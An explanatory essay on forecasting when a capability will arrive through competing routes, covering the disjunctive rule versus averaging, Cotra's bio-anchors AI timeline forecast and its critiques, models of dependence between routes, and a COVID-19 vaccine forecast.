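A preference for middling probabilities leads people to underestimate the chance that every step in a long chain succeeds, and to overestimate the chance that at least one of many alternatives does. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each imply a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with under 10% if each has a 0.5% chance. Many people would treat both 5% and 0.5% as "probably not", and few have enough experience with rare successes to tell them apart.

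If a forecaster also divides each route into too many steps, the two errors may partly cancel in the total. The forecast of which route will get there first could still be badly wrong, because the routes divided into the most steps would look the least likely.

### Checks on the steps and the total

A forecaster can check the product by also estimating the chance of the route as a whole. For A, the record of similar projects suggested a chance between 25% and 36%, which fits the 30% from the three steps. If the product had been 3%, the forecaster should have looked for an unnecessary step or a probability that didn't assume the earlier steps had succeeded. Merging steps can also provide a check. In the 2043 estimate, the probabilities of avoiding each of the five kinds of derailment multiply to 38%. We can then ask directly whether a world otherwise on course would be derailed 62% of the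 time.

For each step, the forecaster should also try to describe how the route could succeed without it. If there is a plausible way, the step is optional, and the forecaster has to add the chance of bypassing it. To improve the conditional estimates, it helps to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded and write down the probable cause. If the cause was a surge of investment, for example, the later steps should become more likely too.

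A small bias repeated across all the inputs can change the estimate a lot. If we halve the chance of failure at each of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, the overall chance rises from 0.4% to about 12%. If we halve the chance of success for each of the twenty routes, the overall chance falls from 64% to 40%. A forecaster who can't tell which set of inputs is better should report the whole range.

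When the list of unlikely routes is long, adding up the individual probabilities is also useful because it gives the expected number of successes. For twenty routes at 5% each, the expected number is one. The forecaster can compare this with how often similar long shots succeeded in the past. If only about one in a hundred did, each route should get about 1%, and the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds falls to 18%.

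## Combining the routes: earliest arrival or weighted average

The calculation that gave 44% for A and B extends to any number of independent routes, provided their estimates share a deadline:

P(capability arrives) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success of the n routes. This is the disjunctive rule. Adding a route C with a 10% chance raises the total to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or just under 50%.

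### From one deadline to every date

The same rule works for any deadline, so a forecaster can apply it to each year in turn. Let S_A(t) be the chance that A has still not succeeded after t years, and define S_B(t) and S_C(t) in the same way. The chance that the capability has not arrived after t years is

S(t) = S_A(t) × S_B(t) × S_C(t).

Working this out for every t gives the whole distribution of the arrival time.

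The calculation is easiest when each route has a constant yearly rate of success, r, however long its developers have already been trying. Then the chance that the route has not succeeded after t years is e^(−rt), and its median wait is 0.693/r, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so

S(t) = e^(−(r_A + r_B + r_C)t).

In other words, the rates add.

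Suppose A, B and C have median waits of 20, 30 and 60 years. Their rates are 3.466%, 2.310% and 1.155% a year, which add up to 6.931%. Dividing 0.693 by that total gives the capability a median wait of 10 years, half that of its fastest route. The table gives the chance of success within various periods. Its last column is the plain average of the three routes' chances, which is the chance that a route picked at random succeeds rather than the chance that at least one does.

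| Years from now | A | B | C | At least one route succeeds | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 21% | 11% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 50% | 37% | 21% | 75% | 36% |
| 30 | 65% | 50% | 29% | 88% | 48% |
| 60 | 88% | 75% | 50% | 98% | 71% |

The rates also give each route's chance of arriving first. They are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the chance is 3/6, or 50%, for A, 33% for B and 17% for C.

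With constant rates, these shares are the same whether the capability arrives early or late. If the rates change, the forecaster has to calculate, for each year, the chance that A succeeds in that year and B and C have not yet succeeded, then add up these chances. The route most likely to have produced the capability can then depend on when it arrives.

Real technologies seldom have constant rates. A route that has not yet worked in a laboratory is unlikely to deliver a finished product next year. If none of the three could succeed in the first five years and the same rates applied after that, the median would be 15 years instead of 10.

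How much the slower routes bring the date forward depends on how uncertain their own dates are. At a constant rate, C has an 11% chance of arriving in the first ten years, even though its median is 60. If we knew that A would arrive in 19 to 21 years, B in 29 to 31 and C in 59 to 61, B and C would make no difference to the date. A forecaster therefore needs more than the median for each route to combine them.

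### When to take an average

Now suppose that the three curves come from three engineers who have studied the same technology, and that the forecaster trusts them equally. Their median estimates are 20, 30 and 60 years. Three opinions do not give the technology three chances to succeed, so the disjunctive rule is wrong here. The forecaster should average the engineers' probabilities for each date:

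P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t),

where each weight is the probability that the engineer is right, and the weights sum to one. The average gives a 20% chance within ten years and a median of about 32 years. The curves are the same as before, but the median is 22 years later. (It isn't 37 years, the average of the three medians, because the forecaster averages probabilities and not dates.)

The choice between the rules depends on whether more than one entry on the list could turn out to be right. Earliest arrival suits competing routes because several of them can work. A weighted average suits differing estimates of one technology's progress because only one rate can be true. Adding a very slow entry also shows how the rules differ. A fourth route with a median wait of 200 years brings the capability's median forward slightly, from 10 years to 9.5, while a fourth engineer whose median estimate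 is 200 years pushes the average back from 32 years to about 46.

The rules also differ in how a forecaster should update after a decade without success. If the three engineers began with equal weights, the pessimist should now get 37% of the weight and the optimist 30%. With three independent routes whose rates we know, we learn nothing from ten years of failure, and the median remaining wait is still ten years.

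Using the wrong rule can produce absurd results. If thirty engineers each give the same technology a median of 30 years, the average is 30 years. A forecaster who treated their estimates as thirty separate routes would get a median of one year.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a current forecast of when AI will automate coding, combines three methods, including one based on the length of the tasks AI can complete and another on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster assigns weights to the methods, and the model uses them to average the estimates. Averaging is right here because all three methods estimate the date of the same event.

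Many forecasts need both rules. Suppose it is equally likely that the rates for routes A, B and C are right or that the problem is much harder and every rate is a fifth as high. The chance of arrival within ten years is 50% under the first hypothesis and 13% under the second. Averaging the two gives 31%, and the median wait is about 20 years. The forecaster should combine the routes within each hypothesis before averaging, because a harder problem slows all three together.

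### Six estimates of one quantity

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, enough to make the economy grow ten times faster, as she explained to Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She forecast something easier to measure, the year when a developer could afford the computing to train a single model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it.

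Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods. GPT-3, a leading language model of that year, had taken about 10²³. She then projected how higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training feasible.

For the first estimate, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing it had taken to produce a brain. She used six answers, which she called biological anchors. Three of them assume a network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in its "horizon", the length of time the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. This can be as short as one word for a language model, but might be months for a model learning to do research. The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

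| Anchor | What training would take | Median number of operations | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted for less efficient design | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
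| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% | 100% |

Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20% and the long-horizon anchor 15%, but Epoch AI has these two weights reversed. For each year, she multiplied the probability under each anchor that developers could afford the training by that anchor's weight, then added the results. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

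Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also reasoned that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would probably have built one. When she tried equal weights as a check, the median hardly moved, but the chances of transformative AI within five and ten years were quite different.

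Cotra used the anchors as rival estimates of the least computing that any workable method would need, although someone could in principle rerun evolution on a computer or train a brain-sized network as separate routes. Only one estimate can be right, so an average is the correct rule. The weights already take the alternatives into account. If a network with a short horizon is enough, nobody needs to rerun evolution, so the 10% on evolution is the chance that evolution's computing is enough and no smaller amount is. Adding the weights from the smallest anchor up to a given one gives the chance that roughly that anchor's amount of computing is sufficient, ignoring the wide uncertainty around each median.

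Applying the disjunctive rule to these weights would have made the forecast later. Adding the weights of the four anchors that require the least compute gives a 65% probability that enough compute for all four is sufficient. Treating those weights as independent chances of success lowers the probability to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 52%. Assuming that all six anchors describe methods that work would be the opposite mistake. The lifetime anchor would then nearly always give the earliest date, because it requires about ten thousand times less compute than any other.

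### The route that was not on the list

Yudkowsky objected that the cheapest workable method would be something Cotra had not considered. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, he compared AI researchers to shoppers, who buy whatever is cheapest and arrives soonest. If human-level AI came as late as 2040, he expected researchers to reach it "via some route that you don't know how to take."

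Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought that a steady rate of improvement in one method could not represent a change of method. He argued that applying the same rate to the past would imply that programmers with 2006 techniques could have matched professional Go players by using 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the first program to match them.

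He also rejected the comparison with biology. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available. He expected AI to differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy. He didn't think averaging several such estimates would help: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." The warning is fair for any average, because if every hypothesis is wrong, no choice of weights will fix the forecast. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covered only the possibility that all her anchors were too low.

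Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Cotra had not assumed modern machine learning would be the first route to transformative AI. She had argued that by the time developers could afford to train one enormous model, somebody would probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. On this reading, the forecast is a soft upper bound on the arrival time, and Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the method was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. His *Forecasting transformative AI* had already listed some cheaper routes, such as programming part of the system by hand, training it more efficiently, and combining many specialised systems.

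That is a disjunctive argument, and by itself it should have moved the forecast earlier. If unlisted routes had an independent 20% chance of succeeding by 2050, Cotra's 47% would rise to 58%. She left her median at about 2050 because other considerations favored a later date. Developers who can afford the computing may still lack the data, or a way to give the model enough practice at hard tasks. Karnofsky reported that Cotra thought her method probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years and underestimated it more than fifty years out, when researchers would have had time to find other approaches.

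The disagreement depended largely on whether the expensive method would work at all, since it provides an upper bound only if it works. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing methods probably would work, given enough computing power and a few decades of improvements. Yudkowsky doubted this and mostly expected the design behind GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even at the size Cotra had calculated for a human-level model.

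In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky cannot both use this doubt to dismiss the estimate and call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky accepts that there is "some justice to that". He thinks the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and he has other reasons for thinking the estimated date is too late.

Yudkowsky proposed adding one route and removing another, changes that move the date in opposite directions. If we halve Cotra's 47% chance by 2050 to allow for his doubts about the big-model route, then add a 20% chance for the unlisted routes, the combined chance is 39%, which is below Cotra's figure. To get an earlier date than Cotra's, he needed to be fairly confident that someone would find another method soon.

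### Why the forecast now looks late

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the 2052 median. We can, however, compare Cotra's assumptions with what has happened since. Scott Alexander did this in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by which time most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. (He counts five anchors, but there were six.)

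Alexander blames the late date mainly on Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected "effective" computing, the amount developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 comparison by John Crox, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer, and she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when the actual figure was about 200%.

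Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed standard halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not directly optimise the training of a model that nobody had yet built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

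We can use a calculation to estimate how much each error mattered. Suppose the training needs 10³⁵ operations, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor and a trillion times what GPT-3 took.

| Yearly growth in effective computing | Years from 2020 until 10³⁵ is affordable |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 22 |
| 4.7-fold, correcting only the amount of computing | 18 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only the algorithms | 13 |
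| 10.7-fold, correcting both | 12 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the first row because she expected the trends to slow as they approached limits. The table still supports Alexander's diagnosis, since correcting the algorithms alone removes most of the difference.

The choice of anchor had a smaller effect on the central date. At 3.6-fold annual growth, each tenfold change in the requirement shifts the date by 1.8 years, so replacing the medium horizon with the short or the long one moves it by four or five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. The weights matter more for the chance of a very early arrival, as Cotra found when she tried equal weights.

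Treating the anchors as six workable routes would not have fixed the forecast. At the measured rate of growth, developers passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ operations around 2025, and the economy is not growing ten times faster. An allowance for unlisted routes would have helped, but only a large one would have been enough. To raise Cotra's 8% by 2030 to 50%, a forecaster in 2020 would have had to give independent unlisted routes a 46% chance of success within ten years.

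Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model had a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he reran it with Epoch's figures, which shows how far the inputs can move the answer. Davidson had also added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, so the 2030 result is not quite what Cotra's original model would give with better numbers.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, about some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that putting their answers into the model gave about a 20% chance that the necessary computing would be attainable by 2050. Cotra's best guess had been about 46%, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters' answers therefore made the forecast later when it needed to be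 earlier.

Alexander also reads Yudkowsky as arguing that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because somebody found a new paradigm first. By early 2026, deep learning seemed to be paying off quickly, and no new paradigm had appeared. If that continues, Yudkowsky will have been closer on the date and Cotra closer on the route, though Yudkowsky had allowed that AI might come by a known method if it came as early as 2025.

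Cotra examined how sensitive her forecast was. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her chances of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. But Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that the model was overconfident because it used single values for trends such as algorithmic efficiency. Cotra averaged over the anchors, where replacing one horizon with the next would move the forecast by four or five years, but used a fixed trend for algorithms, where the error moved it by eight or nine. She could have averaged over different algorithmic trends too. In the simple calculation, a one-in-four chance that algorithms would triple in efficiency every year puts a quarter of the probability at about 2033.

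## Allowing for dependence between routes

Faster progress in algorithms brought all of Cotra's anchors within reach sooner. Competing technologies can also share causes, so a forecaster can estimate each route's chance of success correctly and still get the chance that any of them succeeds wrong. If A, B and C have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of succeeding by 2040, assuming independence gives a 49.6% chance that at least one succeeds. The true chance may be higher or lower, depending on how the routes are connected.

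### What pushes routes together or apart

Routes that need the same input, such as computer hardware in the case of AI, tend to succeed or fail together. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes on a later chapter of Bostrom's book, better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and makes brute-force methods more likely. A shared input can therefore help several routes and still change which of them is likely to reach the capability first.

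Every route needs money, so a funding shortage can stop projects that have no science in common. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, found that developers increasingly gave lack of funding as the reason for ending a drug project. These endings were strongly correlated with periods when raising money from shareholders was becoming more expensive.

Routes can also fail together because the problem itself is hard. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* puts the success rate of industry-sponsored vaccine programmes at 39.6%, using trials from 2000 to January 2020. Yet 15 of the 27 disease categories had no approvals. If programmes were independent, five would all fail only about 8% of the time at that rate. Some of the 15 categories may have had few programmes, but some diseases probably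 resist every kind of vaccine.

Knowledge gained on one route can help another. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected work on whole brain emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning programs that borrow some of the brain's principles without copying it in detail. He thought this would probably happen before anyone had made even a crude emulation. Emulation research could then bring the arrival date forward even if another route reaches the capability first. If researchers learn how neurons compute but cannot scan a whole brain, neuromorphic AI still benefits.

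Competition for money and people makes progress on one route negatively correlated with progress on the others. When a funder with a fixed budget moves money from route A to route B, B speeds up and A slows down. A cut to the whole budget slows both, so a forecaster who lists "funding" as a source of dependence has to say whether the total budget or its division between routes is uncertain.

Developers may also abandon a route once a rival leads. Suppose A has a 50% chance of success in the half of futures where it takes a clear lead and a 10% chance in the other half, or 30% overall. B has a 20% chance in either half if its developers keep working. At least one of the two then succeeds in 60% of the futures where A leads and 28% of the others, or 44% overall. If investors drop B whenever A leads, the 60% falls to 50% and the total to 39%, because B can no longer succeed in futures where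 A leads but fails. This negative dependence would raise the total if each route's overall chance stayed the same, but B's has fallen from 20% to 10%.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, uses a model of drug development to give a reason why a firm might drop a project that could have worked. When a rival using the same technology has not failed, the technology looks more promising, but the firm expects to share the market. If the expected loss from sharing the market outweighs the technology's greater promise, the firm drops the project.

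### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the connections between routes can put limits on the total:

largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ P(capability arrives) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ,

with 100% as the ceiling if the sum is larger. These are known as the Fréchet bounds. For A, B and C, they are 30% and 60%. The total is 30% if B and C succeed only in futures where A does too, and 60% if no two routes ever succeed in the same future. If everything that connects the routes pushes them together, the independent figure of 49.6% becomes the upper limit.

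The same limits apply at every date. In the earlier example with constant rates and median waits of 20, 30 and 60 years, the capability had a median wait of 10 years if the routes were independent. Dependence between the routes could lengthen that to as much as 20 years, but could shorten it only to about 8.

The limits are most useful when one route is much more likely to succeed than the rest. For twenty routes with a 5% chance each, they run from 5% to 100%, so the forecaster needs a model of how the routes depend on each other.

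### A common-cause model

The simplest model assumes that an unknown fact affects every route, and that the routes are independent once we know that fact. For example, the fact might be whether the problem is easy or hard, with each equally likely.

| | If easy (50%) | If hard (50%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| B succeeds | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| C succeeds | 18% | 2% | 10% |
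| At least one succeeds | 73.4% | 16.2% | 44.8% |

The last row applies the disjunctive rule to each column. If the problem is easy, all three routes fail with probability 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.82, or 26.6%. If it is hard, they all fail with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 83.8%. Averaging the chances that at least one route succeeds in each case gives 44.8%. Each route's overall chance is the same as before, so dependence alone explains the drop from 49.6%.

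Successes now cluster. All three routes succeed in 1.6% of futures, compared with 0.6% under independence, and none succeeds in 55.2%, compared with 50.4%. The expected number of successes is 0.6 in both cases, but the capability needs only one, so the extra successes in the easy futures don't make it more likely.

The gap between the two columns is widest if no route can work when the problem is hard. The chances when it is easy must then be 60%, 40% and 20% to keep the same overall figures, and the total is 40.4%. So a forecaster who is confident about the even split and the three overall chances, and who expects an easier problem to help every route, only has to choose a total between about 40% and 50%.

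A second common cause, such as whether funding continues, would turn the two columns into four. A cause can also affect only some of the routes. In the model of COVID-19 vaccines that Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) built for *Preparing for a Pandemic*, some problems stop every vaccine and others stop only vaccines of one type.

### Updating when a route fails

Suppose engineers now find that A cannot deliver the capability. A fails in 50% of the easy futures and 90% of the hard ones, so the chance that the problem is easy becomes

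(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 = 35.7%.

B's chance is now 0.357 × 35% + 0.643 × 5%, or 15.7%, down from 20%. C's falls from 10% to 7.7%. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 46.7% if the problem is easy and 6.9% if it is hard, which averages 21.1% with the new weights. If the routes were independent, it would be 28%.

The forecast of the winning route hardly changes. Before the news, B was twice as likely as C to succeed, and it still is. A common cause that affects all the routes in similar proportions changes the expected arrival time much more than it changes which of the remaining routes is likely to succeed first.

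There is a shortcut for the combined figure. When A fails, the capability can arrive only through the other routes, so their chance is

(P(capability arrives) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)) = (44.8% − 30%) / 70% = 21.1%.

This holds for any kind of dependence. A forecaster who has published a total and a figure for A has therefore committed to a forecast for the case where A fails, and should check that it looks reasonable.

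As with flapping wings, the reason for the failure matters. If the engineers trace it to a flaw that was equally likely whether the problem was easy or hard, the weights should stay at 50%, and the chance that B or C succeeds stays at 26.8%.

A's failure may also help its rivals by releasing money and people. Suppose A's teams move to B and C, doubling the effort on each, and that this gives each route a second, independent try. The chance that B or C succeeds then rises from 21.1% to 34.1%, which is higher than it was before A failed. A 40% increase in effort would be enough to return it to its earlier level, offsetting what A's failure suggests about the difficulty of the problem. These figures overstate the benefit, since a second try is rarely fully independent. Even with doubled effort, the capability is less likely to be reached than before A failed, when its chance was 44.8%. Effort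 on B and C would have to more than triple to restore that chance.

Money doesn't always move to the surviving routes. Krieger studied how drug companies reacted to rivals' failures between 1997 and 2014, using projects in phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a rival's project failed, companies using the same technology for the same disease became more than twice as likely to end their own project. For companies using the same technology for a different disease, the rate of ending projects rose by 18%. Several checks suggested that the companies were responding to the news, rather than that their projects had failed from the same cause at the same time.

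Two routes to one capability are most like two drugs that treat the same disease with different technologies. For such drugs, Krieger found that, on average, a rival's failure did not affect whether companies gave up, but it made them less likely to give up when there were few competitors. This is some evidence that reduced competition encourages the remaining developers to continue, but it does not show whether their drugs worked. It also doesn't support assuming that developers of B will double their efforts when A fails.

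### The beta-factor model and the copula

A capability fails to arrive only if every route fails, just as a plant with a backup pump loses its cooling only if both pumps fail. Reliability engineers can account for dependence between such failures with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and the rest are independent. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. With β at 10%, a common cause disables both with probability 0.1%, and separate failures add 0.008%. The total is about eleven times the chance under independence.

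The standard version assumes identical components, so a forecaster has to adapt it for routes with different chances of success. Suppose half of A's 70% chance of failure comes from a single obstacle that would also stop B and C. The obstacle then exists in 35% of futures. In the other 65% the routes are independent, and we divide their chances by 0.65 to keep each route's overall chance the same, which gives 46.2%, 30.8% and 15.4%. At least one route succeeds in 68.5% of those futures, or 44.5% of all futures. This model suits a capability that a single obstacle could block, for example because every route needs a material that may not exist.

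A one-factor copula replaces the easy and hard states with a continuous scale. Each route i gets a score,

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where M is a factor common to all the routes, Zᵢ is specific to route i, and each is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A succeeds if its score is in the top 30% of that distribution, B if its score is in the top 20%, and C if its score is in the top 10%. The number ρ is the correlation between any two scores. At zero the routes are independent, and at one they rise and fall together, so the total is 30%.

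For a given M the routes are independent, so a computer can apply the disjunctive rule at many values of M and average the results. With ρ at 0.2, the total is 46.1%. With ρ slightly below 0.3, it is 44.8%, the same as in the easy-or-hard model, so the shortcut gives both models the same result if A fails. For these questions, the strength of the dependence matters more than the choice of model.

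Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, used a one-factor copula to simulate a fund that owns 23 early-stage projects for rare diseases. They argued that projects are rarely independent in practice, because two drugs that act in similar ways are likely to have similar test results. They assumed a correlation of 0.20, reasoning that many rare diseases have unrelated genetic causes. This figure was a judgement, because they found no estimates from past projects in the literature.

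The copula is convenient when there are many routes and no obvious common cause, but in this form it can only make routes more likely to succeed or fail together. The table of states can also represent competition. Suppose a funder is equally likely to favour A, giving chances of 50% for A and 5% for B, or to favour B, giving 10% for A and 35% for B. The overall chances are still 30% for A and 20% for B, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is 47%, compared with 44% if the routes were independent.

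### Asking experts about dependence

When there are no past cases to measure, the forecaster has to ask people to judge the dependence. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the ways to do this. Much of its evidence on accuracy comes from *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which compared six methods in two experiments. Business students judged pairs such as height and weight or a share price and its index. The table adapts four of the methods to A and B.

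| Question | How people did |
|---|---|
| What is the correlation between A's success and B's? | Most accurate of the six |
| How strongly are they related, from 1 (very strongly opposed) to 7 (very strongly together)? | Accurate and consistent |
| If B succeeds, what is the chance that A does? | Fourth for accuracy, and often inconsistent |
| What is the chance that both succeed? | Least accurate, and often impossible given the other answers |

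The results favour asking for a correlation, but they may not carry over to new technologies, because nobody has seen A and B compete thousands of times in the way that most people have seen thousands of tall and short people. Other researchers covered by Werner and colleagues considered direct estimates of correlation unreliable, and one study concluded that even trained statisticians would struggle to estimate a correlation from a graph of the data.

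The forecaster needs conditional probabilities, but the students rated them, along with joint probabilities, as the hardest to judge. People easily confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the easy-or-hard model, A's chance if B succeeds is 45%, while B's chance if A succeeds is 30%. The answers also have to fit estimates the expert has already given. Someone who gives A a 30% chance and B a 20% chance can give B at most a 67% chance if A succeeds. An answer of 80% would mean that B succeeds in at least 24% of futures, which contradicts the 20% estimate.

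A forecaster can tell experts the permitted range, though Werner and colleagues warn that this makes the question less intuitive. Giving experts a table to fill in seems to work better. Werner and colleagues cite a study in which people's conditional probabilities became much more consistent when they had a table of joint probabilities to work with. For two routes, experts can divide 100 imagined futures among "both succeed", "only A", "only B" and "neither".

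With more routes, the table soon becomes too large. A complete description of how ten routes could turn out needs 1,023 probabilities. If the routes share a single common cause with two states, they need only 21: the chance of one state, and each route's chance of success in each state. Werner and colleagues describe this indirect approach, in which the analyst adds variables that explain the dependence so that experts can answer simpler questions.

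A forecaster could ask the specialists to name something that would help or harm several routes, such as a cheap, light battery, and to estimate how likely it is. A's developers then estimate A's chance with and without the battery, and B's developers do the same for B. Nobody has to estimate a correlation or assess a technology they don't know. Afterwards, the forecaster works out what the answers imply and asks the specialists whether they agree. For instance, the numbers in the easy-or-hard table imply that A's failure would lower B's chance from 20% to 15.7%. If the specialists think the drop should be larger, they have probably made their estimates for the two states too similar or left out another common cause.

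Two experts can disagree about dependence without either being mistaken, because Werner and colleagues define dependence as a property of a person's beliefs. An expert who is already sure that the problem is hard learns nothing about B from A's failure and so treats the two routes as independent, while an expert who is unsure treats them as dependent. The forecaster should ask each expert how likely the problem is to be hard, rather than average their correlations.

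## A complete forecast checked against events: COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020, developers were working on more than 200 COVID-19 vaccines, and no major Western regulator had approved one. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) forecast when the first would be ready. Its model, published by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, is a full disjunctive forecast that we can now compare with events.

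They defined the capability as a vaccine good enough for approval by a "stringent regulator", the World Health Organization's term for a group that includes the regulators of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Conditional approval, which obliges the company to keep supplying data, counted as success, but emergency authorisation did not. A vaccine also counted if its trial results would have earned approval, because some developers might never apply to a stringent regulator.

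The routes were types of vaccine. A protein subunit vaccine contains a piece of the virus, and an inactivated vaccine contains the whole virus, killed with heat or chemicals. RNA and DNA vaccines carry instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein. Viral vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a different virus, which may or may not replicate in the body. Live attenuated vaccines use a weakened form of the virus itself.

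### From 16 interviews to 30,000 futures

McDonnell and colleagues contacted 80 specialists, and 16 agreed to an hour-long interview. Three of the 16 were working on a leading vaccine. The experts saw historical success rates and adjusted them for a well-funded COVID-19 vaccine. On average, they gave it a 66% chance of getting through laboratory and animal studies, 78% for phase 1, 67% for phase 2, 46% for phase 3 (the large trial that tests whether a vaccine protects people) and 74% for regulatory review. Multiplying these gives about a 12% chance of passing every stage.

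The experts' estimate of success in phase 3 was well below the historical rate of 60% to 70%, although they thought COVID-19 was an easier target than most viruses. They expected hurried developers to let weak vaccines through the early phases, so more would fail in phase 3. Forecasting a chain of steps requires this kind of conditional reasoning. A weakness of the interviews was that the last eight experts saw the average and range of the earlier answers, so the 16 opinions were not independent.

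The experts also estimated how long each stage would take. For phase 3, the model used a best case of 3 months, a most likely case of 9 and a worst case of 18. For regulatory review, it used 1, 3 and 6 months. McDonnell and colleagues then shortened the times by a quarter for inactivated vaccines and by a tenth for RNA vaccines, and lengthened them for most other types.

A computer used these figures to simulate 30,000 futures month by month. Whenever a vaccine reached the end of a phase, the program drew a random number to decide whether it passed. The share of futures with an approval by a given date is the forecast for that date. The disjunctive rule alone would not have been enough, because a vaccine's chances could change during a run when another of the same type succeeded or failed. The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions Methodology* gives the formula:

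new chance = P + C × (A − P),

where P is the original chance of passing the phase, A is the share of same-type vaccines that have passed it so far in that run, and C is the strength of the dependence. C is 12.5% for low dependence, 25% for medium and 50% for high.

If the first RNA vaccine to finish phase 3 fails, A becomes zero and the next RNA vaccine's chance of success falls from 48% to 42%. If the first non-replicating vector vaccine fails, the next one's chance falls from 53% to about 27%. The program doesn't update on failures by small firms, on the assumption that they failed for commercial reasons.

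There was little evidence for these strengths. All five experts who rated the dependence among non-replicating vector vaccines, which use adenoviruses, called it high. Of the seven who rated RNA vaccines, four said low, one medium and two high. Only three rated protein vaccines, and each gave a different answer. McDonnell and colleagues report that many experts "struggled with this question", and used "medium" where few had answered.

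### The forecast, and what it assumed about dependence

In 1.7% of the simulated futures, at least one vaccine won approval by the end of 2020. The share rose to 14% by January 2021, 50% by the end of April, 85% by the end of 2021 and 98% by the end of 2022. In about 0.5% of futures, no vaccine had succeeded by September 2023, when the simulation ended.

| Type | Chance of passing phase 3 | At least one approval by September 2023 | Average wait for the first, if any | First EU authorisation |
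|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein subunit | 64% | 86.6% | 20.9 months | 20 December 2021 |
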